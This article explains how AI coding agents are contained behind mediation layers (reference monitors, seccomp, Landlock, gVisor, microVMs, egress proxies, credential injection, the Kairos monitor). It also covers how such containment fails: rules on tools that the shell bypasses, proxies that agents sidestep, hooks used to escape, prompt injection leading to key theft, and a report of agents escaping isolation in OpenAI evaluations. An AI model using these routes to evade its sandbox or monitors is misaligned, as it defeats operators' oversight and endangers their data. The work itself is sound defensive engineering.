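# Mediation layers that leave an AI agent no direct network or filesystem access

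## What it means for an agent to have no direct access

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that runs it in a loop and any code it writes and runs. On real machines, agents read files, run commands, fetch things from the internet and send their results somewhere, usually with the same rights as the person who started them. With a mediation layer, the agent works in an isolated environment and does not open files or network connections outside it. To reach anything outside, the agent sends a request to a separate program, the mediator, which carries out the request, passes it on or refuses it.

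Designers disagree about where the mediator belongs. Some put it at the exits of a virtual machine. Others let the model only propose actions, which an ordinary program then performs. Some give the agent unforgeable references to the specific resources it may use, and others want a formally verified kernel or separate hardware underneath. All of these designs draw on a few ideas from operating systems, most of them fifty years old.

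Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The agent must read a repository (the folder that holds the project's source code), download one package, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes into the shared code. The developer's private key, a secret file that proves her identity to other machines, is stored elsewhere on the same disk.

### System calls

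A running program, or process, cannot reach the disk or the network card by itself. It has to make a system call, which means putting the operation's number and arguments, such as a file name, in an agreed place and executing a special instruction. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then checks whether the process's user is allowed to perform the operation and, if so, performs it and returns the result.

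The processor enforces this detour. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the simplest form of the mechanism. The processor keeps a privileged state bit, and a program can change the limits on its own memory only while that bit is on. A user program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that, in the same step, transfers control to the supervisor (the kernel, in today's terms) at an entry point fixed in advance, so the program's own code never runs with the privilege.

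Strictly speaking, every program's access is already indirect, because the kernel is a mediator of a kind. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes it as a mechanism that authorizes requests from processes to operate on files and sockets. But an ordinary kernel only compares the user's identity with the file's permissions, and doesn't check whether the task requires the file. Since a developer may read her own private key, an agent running as her may read it too, even if it is repairing a test that doesn't require the key.

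"Direct access" here means that the agent's system calls act on the operator's files and network with the user's rights, without first being checked against the task. An agent without direct access still makes thousands of system calls and can write temporary files inside its environment, but none of its calls reach outside that environment.

The agent can open a file in two ways. In a tool call, the model produces structured text, such as the name of a reading tool and a path, and the loop program parses the text and opens the file. Alternatively, the model writes a short script, the loop program starts a shell, the shell starts an interpreter, and the interpreter opens the file. Both end in the same system call from a process with the developer's rights, but a rule attached to the tool applies only to the first. IT guidance from the University of Vermont on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding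 agent, warns that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin give the example of a private key. If a rule denies the reading tool access to the key, the shell can still print the same file. Anthropic's own documentation says that rules on the text of a command are not a security boundary around the program, and that an agent with a shell can reach the network whatever the rules for its web tool.

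An instruction in the prompt removes even less access. According to Anthropic, it shapes what the model tries to do but does not change what Claude Code allows. Telling an agent "Do not touch the key" makes it less likely to attempt a system call that accesses the key, but if it makes the call anyway, the call succeeds.

Limits set by the operating system, by contrast, apply to a process and everything it starts. Anthropic documents a sandbox of this kind for Claude Code's shell. But its documented default in May 2026 let the shell read the entire computer except certain denied directories, so the developer's key was safe only if its directory was among them.

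### The reference monitor

The standard for such a mechanism comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), the report of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel's difficult case was a hostile user with a legitimate account who can write and run any program. Keeping outsiders off the machine doesn't protect against this user, and an agent with a shell is in much the same position.

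Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorized references. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". Three requirements come with it:

1. The mechanism must be tamper proof. An attacker who can alter the check has no need to pass it.
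2. Every reference must go through it. If the designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, much as a reference monitor would. For input and output, however, the program called the supervisor, which acted as an extension of that user. Most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, which breaks the second requirement. If the supervisor itself is treated as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions are far too many to check, and several teams had already broken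 into it. A coding agent with rules on its tools but none on its shell has the same flaw as GCOS III, because actions that need checking run where the check doesn't apply.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. "Trusted" means that security depends on a component, whether or not the component deserves that trust. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanism, the reference monitor and the policy in the base for agents. The policy is the operator's written rules for what to release, and a wrong line in it can do as much damage as a bug in the kernel. Tools are generally outside the base, except for parts that help with enforcement. The reference monitor can be more than one program. For example, an egress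 proxy, which receives all outgoing network requests, can share the work with a gateway for tool calls, provided that together they intercept every security-relevant action before it happens and the agent cannot bypass them.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave Anderson's second requirement its current name, complete mediation, and stated it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied the rule to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering earlier decisions, because the authority behind a decision may have changed since.

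That last warning applies to current designs. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a mediator that intercepts system calls before the kernel executes them, so a denied operation never takes effect. When fixed rules don't settle a call, a language model judges whether it is necessary for the task and safe. The mediator then reuses that decision for identical requests during the rest of the run. Reuse is sound as long as nothing the decision was based on has changed, but each file the agent reads can change the purpose of the next identical request.

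### Confinement and authorization

A reference monitor receives every request, but it may not release the right ones. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), a design for a monitor at the edge of a virtual machine, distinguishes confinement from authorization. Confinement means that effects leave the environment only through the mediator, and only after the mediator releases them. An effect is anything the agent does that can be observed outside the environment. Authorization is the decision about which effects the mediator should release.

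In their account, confinement rests on three assumptions. The first is that the monitor controls every channel leading out. The second is that the company running the model does not collude with the attacker, which matters because the agent must constantly exchange data with the model. The third is that the host machine and the monitor work correctly. Under these assumptions, the agent can only place requests on the controlled channels, however it behaves. The monitor releases each request, refuses it or holds it for later, and the outside world receives only what the monitor has released. So every effect passes through the monitor, none becomes irreversible before its release, and a refused effect never reaches the outside world. No step of the argument depends on how the model was trained or the input it has just received, so the result holds for any model.

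Hempel and colleagues' guarantee does not cover escapes from the isolation layer or covert channels, in which a program signals through a side effect of permitted behaviour. Their definition of confinement is also weaker than the older one in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, under which a confined program can use data but cannot release it. A mediator that releases everything still satisfies the newer definition, so the private key could leave inside a pull request without violating it.

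Any further protection for the developer depends on authorization, which the proofs do not cover. The mediator needs a statement of what she intended, but she has written only one sentence about a failing test. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes showing that a policy captures the intended constraints as an open research problem; enforcing the policy, however strictly, does not show this. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) identifies a different difficulty, which is that traditional trusted components are deterministic, whereas nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy correctly. That is a good reason to keep language models out of the trusted computing base. Hempel and colleagues keep theirs out of the trusted base for confinement, although a model still decides cases that their written policy leaves open. But determinism alone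 would not ensure that a policy captures the developer's intent. A deterministic rule that allows uploads only to the company's code host, for example, would still allow an upload there that contains the key.

The remaining option is to attack the system and count how many attacks succeed. Hempel and colleagues state that authorization "can only be measured". When an automated attacker rewrote its injected instructions over six rounds to get past Kairos, 8.8% of the attacks succeeded, against 52.4% with no defence. They treat 8.8% as a lower bound, since this attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, and a real one might know the design. Anderson had earlier observed that the teams the military hired to break into its computers could find flaws, but that if they found none, the security of the system was still unknown.

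### The agent as an untrusted program

A threat model states what defenders assume about their opponent. For a mediation layer, they assume that the agent may request anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the AI model as untrusted whether a forbidden action comes from outside manipulation, error, or misaligned objectives, meaning that the model has aims of its own that differ from its users' aims.

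In the running example, any of the three causes could lead the agent to send out the key. A text file in the repository may contain a prompt injection (an outsider's instruction in material the agent reads), which the agent follows. The agent may collect configuration files to explain the test failure and include the key by mistake. Or the model may have some purpose of its own for which a key is useful. The same bytes leave the machine in each case, so a mediator can stop them without identifying the cause.

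If the model is untrusted, it is also a possible attacker of the mediator, so every interface it can reach must withstand deliberate abuse, just as a kernel must handle any system call from a hostile process. This precaution guards against the agent itself as well as outsiders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

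Most agent software began from the opposite assumption, that the model would cooperate. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that coding agents took on the functions of an operating system within three years under this assumption, so protections came late and were mostly advisory. Anderson had the same complaint about the commercial systems of 1972, whose designers expected only accidents and built controls to contain them.

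*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against relying only on making the model itself reliable, because persistent attackers have so far got past defences of this kind. It grants that a well-behaved model reduces the burden on the other defences. Past attacks don't prove anything about future models, but they are a strong reason to want a second defence that doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

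The assumption always holds for confinement but usually does not hold for authorization. For authorization, Hempel and colleagues assume that an injected agent follows the attacker's instructions fully but does not deliberately disguise the data it sends. They claim only confinement against an agent that does disguise its data.

### What the repair needs

The mediator's task becomes concrete once one writes down what the repair requires. The table assumes that the model runs on its provider's computers.

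| Step | Inside the agent's environment | What must pass the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the model | The loop program assembles the task and what the agent has read so far | Requests to the model provider that contain this text |
| Read the repository | The agent searches and opens source files | Requests for files in the repository's folder |
| Download the package | An installer looks up the name and version | A request to a package registry, which sends the package back |
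| Run the tests | Processes execute code from the repository and the package | Nothing |
| Save the repair | The agent edits source files | Writes to files in the repository's folder |
| Open the pull request | The agent records its changes as a commit | An upload to the code host and a request to open the pull request |

Reading is a borderline case. Hempel and colleagues use the word "effect" only for what others can observe, such as a write or a network request, and a read changes nothing. The table includes reads because the request crosses the boundary and the mediator can refuse it. The tests need no effects, but they execute a package that neither the developer nor the agent wrote, and that code may attempt any system call.

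The agent must never cause the contents of the private key to leave the machine. No step in the table needs the key, so under the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the rights its job requires, the mediator should refuse even to read it. The first row makes this more urgent, because once the agent has read the key, its next request to the model provider may well contain it, and Kairos treats that channel as internal.

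Saltzer and Schroeder would have the operator list what is allowed and refuse everything else. If she forgets to list the package registry, the download fails and she notices within minutes. If she instead lists what is forbidden and forgets the folder with the key, everything works, and she may not notice the mistake until someone else uses the key. Even a list of allowed destinations doesn't stop the key from leaking, because the list includes the code host, and the agent could upload the key there as easily as the repair.

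## How an operating system takes direct access away

A list of permitted destinations helps only if the agent's programs can connect only through the program that checks the list. Similarly, a key stored in a file is safe only if no program that the agent starts can open the file. Since rules on tool calls do not cover the processes that a call starts, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing these limits in the operating system.

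### From namespaces to virtual machines

Linux systems have five common mechanisms for isolating a process, described here roughly from weakest to strongest. Designers usually combine several of them.

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a resource that the kernel normally shares among all processes, such as the file tree, the list of running processes or the network interfaces. Containers, the packages in which much server software runs, rely on namespaces. When a process in a container opens a file, the kernel looks up the path in the container's own tree. If that tree doesn't include the folder with the developer's key, looking up the key fails as it would for a file that never existed.

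Namespaces, however, leave the host's kernel exposed. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, code in a container makes system calls directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the code escape. Anthropic's hardened configuration therefore strips the container of administrator rights, runs the agent as an ordinary user and prevents its processes from gaining rights later.

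Seccomp, Linux's filter for system calls, limits how much of the kernel a process can reach. The process installs a short filter program, and the kernel runs it on each system call's number and arguments before executing the call. Depending on the result, the kernel executes the call, returns an error, ends the process or passes the decision to another program. Child processes inherit the filter, and if a process has several filters, the kernel applies the strictest result. Docker, a widely used container system, blocks about 44 system calls by default. Blocking a call also keeps the process from using it to reach bugs in the kernel code that handles it.

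A seccomp filter still can't protect the key. To open a file, a program gives the kernel the memory address that holds the file's name. The filter receives the address but can't read what is there, so it can't distinguish a request for a source file from a request for the key. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, this restriction prevents time-of-check-to-time-of-use races, which are common in tools that intercept system calls. In such a race, another thread could swap the name after the filter reads it and before the kernel reads it again to open the file. The same page warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

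Landlock, another part of the Linux kernel, can distinguish between the two files. Salaün (2026) describes in *Landlock* how a process uses it to restrict itself. The process first lists the kinds of action to forbid by default, such as reading, writing or connecting. It then adds exceptions for particular folders and ports. For the repair, it might allow reading in the system library folders, and both reading and writing in the repository. Finally, it applies the rules to itself, after which neither it nor its children can remove them. They can add further layers of rules, and a file opens only if every layer allows it. None of this needs administrator rights, which is convenient on a developer's laptop.

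Landlock controls network access much more coarsely than file access. Its rules can restrict TCP ports (since version 4 of its interface) and UDP ports (since version 10), but not hosts. Nearly all secure websites use port 443, so a rule that lets the agent reach the package registry also lets it reach an attacker's server. For files, Landlock checks permission only when a process opens a file, so a file that was already open when the rules took effect stays readable unless whoever starts the sandbox closes it first. Landlock also runs inside the host's kernel, so it offers no protection if that kernel has an exploitable flaw elsewhere.

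gVisor, a project from Google, puts a second kernel in front of the host's. It is an ordinary program that intercepts the sandbox's system calls and carries out most of them itself. Malicious code would have to exploit gVisor first, and even then would have only limited access to the real kernel. The cost depends on the work. Anthropic gives an overhead of about zero for pure computation, a factor of two for simple system calls, and up to 10 to 200 times for programs that constantly open and close files. A test suite that loads thousands of small source files could be an expensive case. Anthropic nevertheless uses gVisor for the code that its Claude models run on the claude.ai website, as it reports in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

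A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few virtual devices. The agent's system calls go to this guest kernel, and the processor's virtualization features keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. A flaw in the guest kernel therefore doesn't directly compromise the host. The host's security still depends on the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machine, and on the code that imitates devices such as disks. Firecracker, a microVM program developed at Amazon, leaves out most such devices. It can start a machine in under 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MiB of additional memory.

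Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because its safety depends heavily on the quality of the hypervisor and the device code. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) takes this into account by comparing five products in three classes (microVMs, user-space kernels and containers) on criteria such as their record of published flaws and how quickly they release patches. Differences between products in the same class come from the products themselves, not the type of isolation.

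### One way out to the network

The repair needs three outside services: the model provider, the package registry and the code host. The operator allows only these by starting with no network and adding a single path.

1. She removes the network interface. The sandbox runs in a network namespace with no link to the outside, or in a virtual machine with no external network card. Any attempt to connect directly to another host fails, and so does any attempt to look up its address.
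2. She adds one local socket. An egress proxy runs on the host, and the operator makes its Unix socket, an endpoint through which programs on the same machine exchange data, available inside the sandbox. A microVM uses a comparable channel between guest and host, called vsock. Since most tools expect a network address, a small relay inside the sandbox can listen on a local port and pass the traffic on to the socket.
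3. She leaves name resolution to the proxy. The package installer asks for the registry by name, and the proxy finds the numerical address. Lookups by the agent itself would open a second path, because the queries can carry data. NVIDIA recommends allowing only designated, trusted resolvers for this reason.
4. She gives the proxy a list of permitted destinations. It connects to the registry because the registry is on the list, and refuses a host that isn't.

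An environment variable can't replace the first two steps. Developers often put a proxy's address in a variable named HTTP_PROXY, which is text that each process receives when it starts. A program's networking code may read the variable and send its requests to the proxy, or it may ignore the variable and ask the kernel for a direct connection. The kernel doesn't check the variable, so it will make the connection. Common tools such as git and the package installers pip and npm use the setting, according to Anthropic, but the standard request function in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, ignores it by default. One of the repository's tests could therefore bypass the proxy by accident. Once the sandbox has no network interface, programs that read the variable can still connect through the proxy, and programs that ignore it can't connect at all.

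Operators who have to keep a network interface can configure the firewall to redirect every outgoing connection to a transparent proxy, which works even if the program has no proxy settings. In a cloud data centre, they can place the agents in a private network with no internet gateway and block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy.

Encryption limits what the proxy can check. Most traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, so an ordinary proxy can identify the host a client requests but cannot read the data it forwards. Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime works this way by default, and the company warns that code inside the sandbox may still be able to reach hosts outside the list. A stricter proxy decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again. This requires the operator to install the proxy's own certificate in the sandbox, so that programs there accept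 the proxy in place of the real server. The proxy can then allow downloads from the registry while refusing uploads. But it also handles every password and file in plain text, which makes it a much more sensitive part of the trusted computing base.

Even a proxy that enforces its list correctly may allow more than the operator intended. After files left Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, Cowork, through an approved domain, the company concluded that allowing a domain grants access to every function reachable through it. Anthropic also reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was a proxy it wrote itself. This is one company's experience, but it is unsurprising, because attackers and defenders have worked on the standard isolation mechanisms for years, while a new custom proxy has had no such scrutiny.

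The list can also change during a run. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a sandbox that downloads its dependencies and then loses access to the sites they came from. In the repair, the operator would remove the registry from the list after the package downloads and before the tests run its code. The agent still needs to reach the model provider and the code host, but the tests need neither, so she could run them in a separate sandbox without any socket.

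### Only the working directory

The operator can set up the filesystem in the same way, starting from an empty tree. She mounts the system's tools and libraries read-only, adds the repository's folder, and provides a temporary in-memory directory that disappears when the sandbox stops. The key's folder is absent, so she doesn't need a rule to block it and can't forget to write one. Anthropic's Cowork follows this pattern with a full virtual machine, in which the agent's code can access only the folder the user selected and a settings folder.

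Limiting the agent to the repository doesn't protect secrets inside it. Projects often contain passwords for local testing, tokens for package registries or private keys that somebody saved in the wrong place. Read-only access is enough to expose them. Anthropic recommends excluding files that contain secrets before mounting the folder, or copying only the source files the agent needs.

A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. The program that prepares the mount has to follow each link to its real location before checking whether that location is permitted. Otherwise a link inside the repository could lead to a folder outside it.

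The agent has to write files as well as read them. Anthropic lets Cowork users choose between read-only access, full access, and access that permits changes but no deletions. Another option is an overlay filesystem, which stores the agent's changes in a separate layer and leaves the originals untouched. The developer can then inspect the changes and apply or discard them. Salaün notes that Landlock rules on the underlying layers do not carry over to the merged folder that the agent uses, so an operator who combines Landlock with an overlay must write rules for the merged folder.

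An agent that can write to a repository can use it to escape the sandbox, though slowly. Some of the repository's files contain commands that the developer's own tools will run later. Hooks, for example, are scripts that start automatically on events such as a commit or a new prompt. If the agent edits a hook and the developer later triggers it outside the sandbox, the agent's commands run with the developer's permissions. NVIDIA's mandatory controls therefore include blocking the agent from writing to any agent configuration file, wherever it is, even if the user approves the change. The operator can mount these files read-only, but the agent has to change the source code to make the repair, so that code still needs a review before anyone runs it outside the sandbox.

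### Secrets that stay outside the sandbox

The agent can open the pull request only if the code host accepts that it is acting for the developer. This usually requires an access token, a secret string sent with each request. The simplest method is to put the token in an environment variable inside the sandbox, where the agent, the tests and the downloaded package can all read it. Cloudflare also discusses identity tokens, which a sandbox exchanges for very short-lived access tokens. This exchange limits the damage from a leak, but many services don't support it.

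With credential injection, the agent sends its request to the code host without a token. The request leaves the sandbox through the socket and reaches the proxy, which checks the destination, adds the token and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. The response comes back the same way. Unless the service repeats the token in its response, the token never enters the sandbox, so neither a prompt injection nor a mistake by the agent can reveal it.

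Cloudflare's hosted sandboxes let an operator write a short JavaScript function, called an outbound handler, and attach it to a host name. Any request from the sandbox to that host passes through the function, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. The function can log, alter or refuse the request, or add a token to it. It also receives the sandbox's identifier, so when agents in different sandboxes contact the same code host, it can add a different token for each, or no token for one of them.

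Encryption complicates injection as well, since a proxy can't add a token to a request it can't read. Anthropic's guidance has a different solution for each kind of traffic. For requests to the Claude model, the operator points the agent's software at the proxy's address. The software then sends unencrypted requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them to the real service. For version control, the agent can call a special tool that passes its commands to a program on the host machine, and that program authenticates with the code-hosting service. Other encrypted services need the decrypting proxy described above. A special tool avoids the need to intercept encrypted traffic, but someone has to write one for each service.

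Injection protects a token from theft but doesn't stop the agent from using it. If the developer's token covers all her repositories, the agent can ask the proxy to upload to any of them, and the proxy will attach the token each time. She can reduce this risk with a token valid for only one repository. If the code host doesn't offer such tokens, Cloudflare suggests putting the restriction in the handler. One of its example handlers refuses every request that does more than fetch data. For the repair, the operator would need to add an exception for the upload and the pull request.

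### Splitting the rules between the kernel and a supervisor

Containers and virtual machines suit long-running services better than they suit an agent that starts dozens of short commands a minute on a laptop. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for such agents that needs no administrator rights. The kernel alone enforces any rule the operator can fully specify before the program starts. When a rule depends on what the program does while running, the kernel pauses the relevant system call and passes the decision to a supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox.

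| Rule | Enforced by |
|---|---|
| Which folders the program may read or write | Landlock |
| Which TCP ports it may use, if the host doesn't matter | Landlock |
| Which system calls it may never make | Seccomp |
| Which hosts it may contact | Supervisor |
| Which web requests it may send, by method, host and path | Local proxy, to which the supervisor redirects the connection |
| Whether a program may start with certain arguments | Supervisor |
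| Whether changes to files become permanent | Supervisor, or a special filesystem under its control |

In the supervised half, when the installer tries to connect to the package registry, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the destination address from the installer's memory once and checks the copy against its list. It then duplicates the installer's socket and makes the connection itself, using the checked copy. The kernel never resumes the original call, so it never reads the installer's memory again. Changing the address after the check therefore has no effect, which prevents the race that seccomp filters avoid by not reading memory.

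Starting a program is harder to handle, because the kernel has to resume that call and will read the arguments again. The supervisor first freezes every process that could change them, and refuses the call if it can't. Wang and Zheng use the arguments as a signal rather than a security boundary, since hostile code can rename a forbidden program or write its own version. For example, when the test runner starts, the supervisor can withdraw network access for the rest of the run, which is what the repair needs after the download.

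Sandlock can also divide a task into stages connected by pipes. One stage might read private data without network access, while the next has network access but receives only what comes through the pipe. The kernel enforces these limits even if an attacker takes over a stage. It doesn't control what goes through the pipe, though, so a compromised first stage could still send the private data to the second.

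Sandlock's measured overhead is low. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, which took about 44 times as long under Docker. The database Redis handled 75,200 writes per second in the sandbox and 75,500 outside it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Under Docker, it reached about 76% of its normal speed. But the Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so it is weak evidence of how much the supervisor slows a program. Wang and Zheng also timed the exchange of a short message and its reply, which took 55 microseconds with the supervisor involved in each transmission, instead of 20. The extra 35 microseconds would be negligible for an agent, since a single call to a model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds.

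The evidence for security is thinner. Sandlock passed all ten checks that Wang and Zheng ran, such as trying to read a forbidden file or contact a host that was not on the list. These checks show that the rules work as written, but no attacker tried to defeat them. All measurements come from one workstation with a laptop processor. The implementation has about 7,000 lines of code, which is close to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse. However, the trusted computing base also includes the agent's runtime software and the entire host kernel. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for machines shared by several possibly hostile customers.

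They also had to send all UDP traffic through the supervisor, because the version of Landlock they used had no rules for UDP. The interface that Salaün documented in June 2026 has such rules, so the kernel could now limit UDP ports itself. Restricting traffic to particular hosts would still need the supervisor.

### A scale for enforcement strength

Vendors call all of these arrangements "sandboxes", from an environment variable to a virtual machine. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, recommends a March 2026 taxonomy that distinguishes them. The taxonomy rates from 0 to 4 how strongly a product enforces its limits. The examples below come from its scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

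| Score | Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing restricts the process | A program with the user's full rights |
| 1 | Cooperative | The process can ignore or undo the restriction | A proxy address in an environment variable |
| 2 | Software-enforced | The process can't get around it from inside, but the operator can change it during the run | Namespaces with resource limits; a proxy to which the firewall redirects all traffic |
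| 3 | Kernel-enforced | Not even the operator can weaken it during the session | Landlock; seccomp; also gVisor |
| 4 | Structural | The protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox | A microVM; no network interface; tokens that an outside proxy adds |

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a project by georgebuilds, scores each product separately on seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. For example, E2B, a service that runs agents in Firecracker microVMs, scores 4 for isolation but only 1 for credentials, because it supplies secrets as environment variables that the agent can read. According to georgebuilds, the most common setup combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, which gives a false sense of security. The taxonomy counts a product as addressing data theft only if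 it scores at least 2 on each of the file, network and credential layers.

These scores are best treated as provisional. The project had rated 26 products in a first version that the community had not yet reviewed, and TechRadar's columnist notes that nearly all the ratings were based on documentation rather than hands-on tests. The scale has also been read in different ways. The column puts namespaces at 3, while the guide gives them 2 unless they are combined with seccomp, Landlock or a similar mechanism.

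The scale also combines whether the agent can get around a restriction with whether the operator can relax it, and these don't always go together. gVisor and Landlock both score 3, although Landlock leaves every permitted system call to the host's kernel and gVisor passes on only a few. A high score therefore doesn't mean the code behind it has fewer flaws.

georgebuilds rates a combination of products by taking the higher score at each layer. This works only if the stronger product covers every route. A strict proxy adds nothing if the sandbox still has a network interface that bypasses it.

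Under the guide, the repair in a microVM would score a 4 for having no network interface. But the upload to the code host leaves through the socket, and the proxy that allows or blocks it is ordinary software that the operator can reconfigure at any time, which matches the description of a 2. The private key is safest if it never enters the virtual machine, because then its safety doesn't depend on what the proxy allows.

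## The case for monitoring the exits of a virtual machine

A virtual machine has only the exits that its operator builds into it. To make the repair, the agent needs access to the repository, a path to the network and a link to the developer. Mediators at these exits receive every request, however the agent produced it. Kairos, the monitor by Hempel and colleagues, monitors coding agents this way without modifying them.

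### Coverage that doesn't depend on the agent

The usual alternative is to check tool calls inside the agent's own software. A check there can use the tool's name and arguments, which reveal more about the purpose of an action than a bare file write does. But like the rules on Claude Code's tools, such a check doesn't cover what a script does after the agent starts it. Hempel and colleagues give the example of FORGE, a policy checker for agents, which doesn't cover raw network connections or the effects of shell commands.

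Putting a check on every path from the agent to the system requires a complete list of those paths, which can be hard to make. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an experimental operating system for agents. Its author first claimed complete mediation over 123 paths, then withdrew the claim after a recount found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated. Six paths at the system-call interface still had no check. The author had built the system and could read all of its code. An operator who buys a closed-source agent can't read its code, and the next update may add more paths.

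The boundary of a virtual machine has far fewer channels to monitor. Kairos has three, and an update to the agent can't add a fourth. Hempel and colleagues could therefore use a commercial closed-source coding agent in their deployed version. Defences inside the agent's framework require modifying the framework and re-establishing their guarantees after every update.

Forcing all network traffic through a gate leaves some paths open. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of control functions in agent frameworks, describes two ways to do this on Linux, one with a network namespace and one with small programs in the kernel that permit connections only to the gate. Neither covers a process that writes to a shared folder that another program acts on, or that passes data to a local program through messages or shared memory. All the violations measured in the study went over the network, so this gap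 mattered little there. It matters more for a coding agent, which mainly produces files. When the agent runs in a virtual machine, local messages and shared memory stay inside the machine, and the shared folder becomes one of the monitored channels.

### Events at the boundary

The monitor can't look inside the virtual machine, so Hempel and colleagues describe the agent entirely by what crosses the boundary. Each crossing is an event with five parts:

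*e* = (channel, direction, operation, object, content)

An event's channel is file, network or control, and its direction is out of the machine or into it. The operation might be a write or a web request. The object is what is at the other end, such as a path, a server or the developer, and the content is the data itself. An event has no field for its cause, so a tool call and a script that write the same file produce the same event. The agent's trace is the list of events in time order.

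The repair would produce events like these:

| Step | Channel | Direction | Operation | Object | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the task | Control | In | Start command | The developer | Her sentence about the failing test |
| Read the code | File | In | Read | A path in the repository | The file's text |
| Ask for the package | Network | Out | GET request | The package registry | Name and version |
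| Receive the package | Network | In | Response | The package registry | The package |
| Save the repair | File | Out | Write | A path in the repository | The changed code |
| Upload the commit | Network | Out | POST request | The code host | The commit |
| Open the pull request | Network | Out | POST request | The code host | Title and description |

Requests to the model provider also cross the network channel between nearly all of these steps. The tests run inside the machine and produce events only when they read or write repository files. Temporary files elsewhere in the machine produce no events, because Hempel and colleagues count them as part of the agent's own state. The developer's private key produces none either, because it is stored outside the repository's folder, the only folder the machine receives.

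### The file channel

The file channel gives the agent access to the developer's working directory, which for the repair is the repository's folder. Kairos places an overlay filesystem on top of this directory. The overlay only reads the directory, which is its lower layer, and writes all changes to a separate upper layer. The agent works on a merged view of both layers.

Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, how this leaves the originals intact. When a program opens a file for writing, the overlay copies the file to the upper layer, and the writes go to the copy. When a program deletes a file, the overlay hides the original by putting a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer. The upper layer therefore contains exactly what the agent has changed.

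The merged view reaches the agent through virtio-fs, a shared filesystem for virtual machines. The virtual machine's kernel sends each file operation as a request to a process on the host, which carries it out. Host programs that provide filesystems this way normally trust the kernel sending the requests, because that kernel controls the whole computer anyway. According to the virtiofs documentation, the requests here come from an untrusted virtual machine, so the host process uses an implementation hardened against it.

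The 2019 KVM Forum slides *virtio-fs* describe further limits on that host process. The process has administrator rights, but a mount namespace restricts it to the shared directory and a seccomp filter restricts its system calls. An agent that exploited a flaw in the process would therefore not immediately gain access to the private key. However, the version in the slides leaves file permission checks to the guest. If the agent takes over the guest's kernel, it can bypass permissions inside the shared directory, including those that stop ordinary users from reading a password file in the repository.

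Virtio-fs can also map a file's contents into the virtual machine's memory. Reads and writes then need no request to the host process, which makes them faster but would leave gaps in the monitor's trace. In Kairos, the host process carries out every file operation.

### The network and control channels

For the network, Kairos uses mitmproxy, an open-source proxy that decrypts traffic. When the package installer contacts the registry, the exchange works as follows:

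1. The installer opens a connection to the registry, and a firewall rule redirects it to the proxy.
2. The installer begins the encryption handshake and names the host it wants.
3. The proxy pauses the handshake, connects to the real registry and reads the registry's certificate.
4. The proxy creates its own certificate for the same name and completes the handshake. The installer accepts it because the virtual machine trusts the proxy's certificate authority, which signed it.
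5. The installer sends its request, the proxy decrypts it, and the monitor decides whether to forward it.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) explains why checks in the kernel can't replace monitoring at a virtual machine's exits. Kernel checks can restrict which servers a program contacts, but encryption hides the request's method, so they can't distinguish a download from an upload. A monitor that makes this distinction must run in a proxy or at a point before encryption. Hempel and colleagues reject one such point, the agent's encryption library, because a check there works only for the libraries its designers anticipated.

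Some programs don't work with a decrypting proxy. According to mitmproxy's *About Certificates*, applications that use certificate pinning accept only certificates specified in advance, so they reject the proxy's certificate unless someone modifies the application. The operator can exempt particular servers from decryption, but then the monitor can't read traffic to or from those servers. "Unmodified agent" therefore means one that accepts the proxy's certificate.

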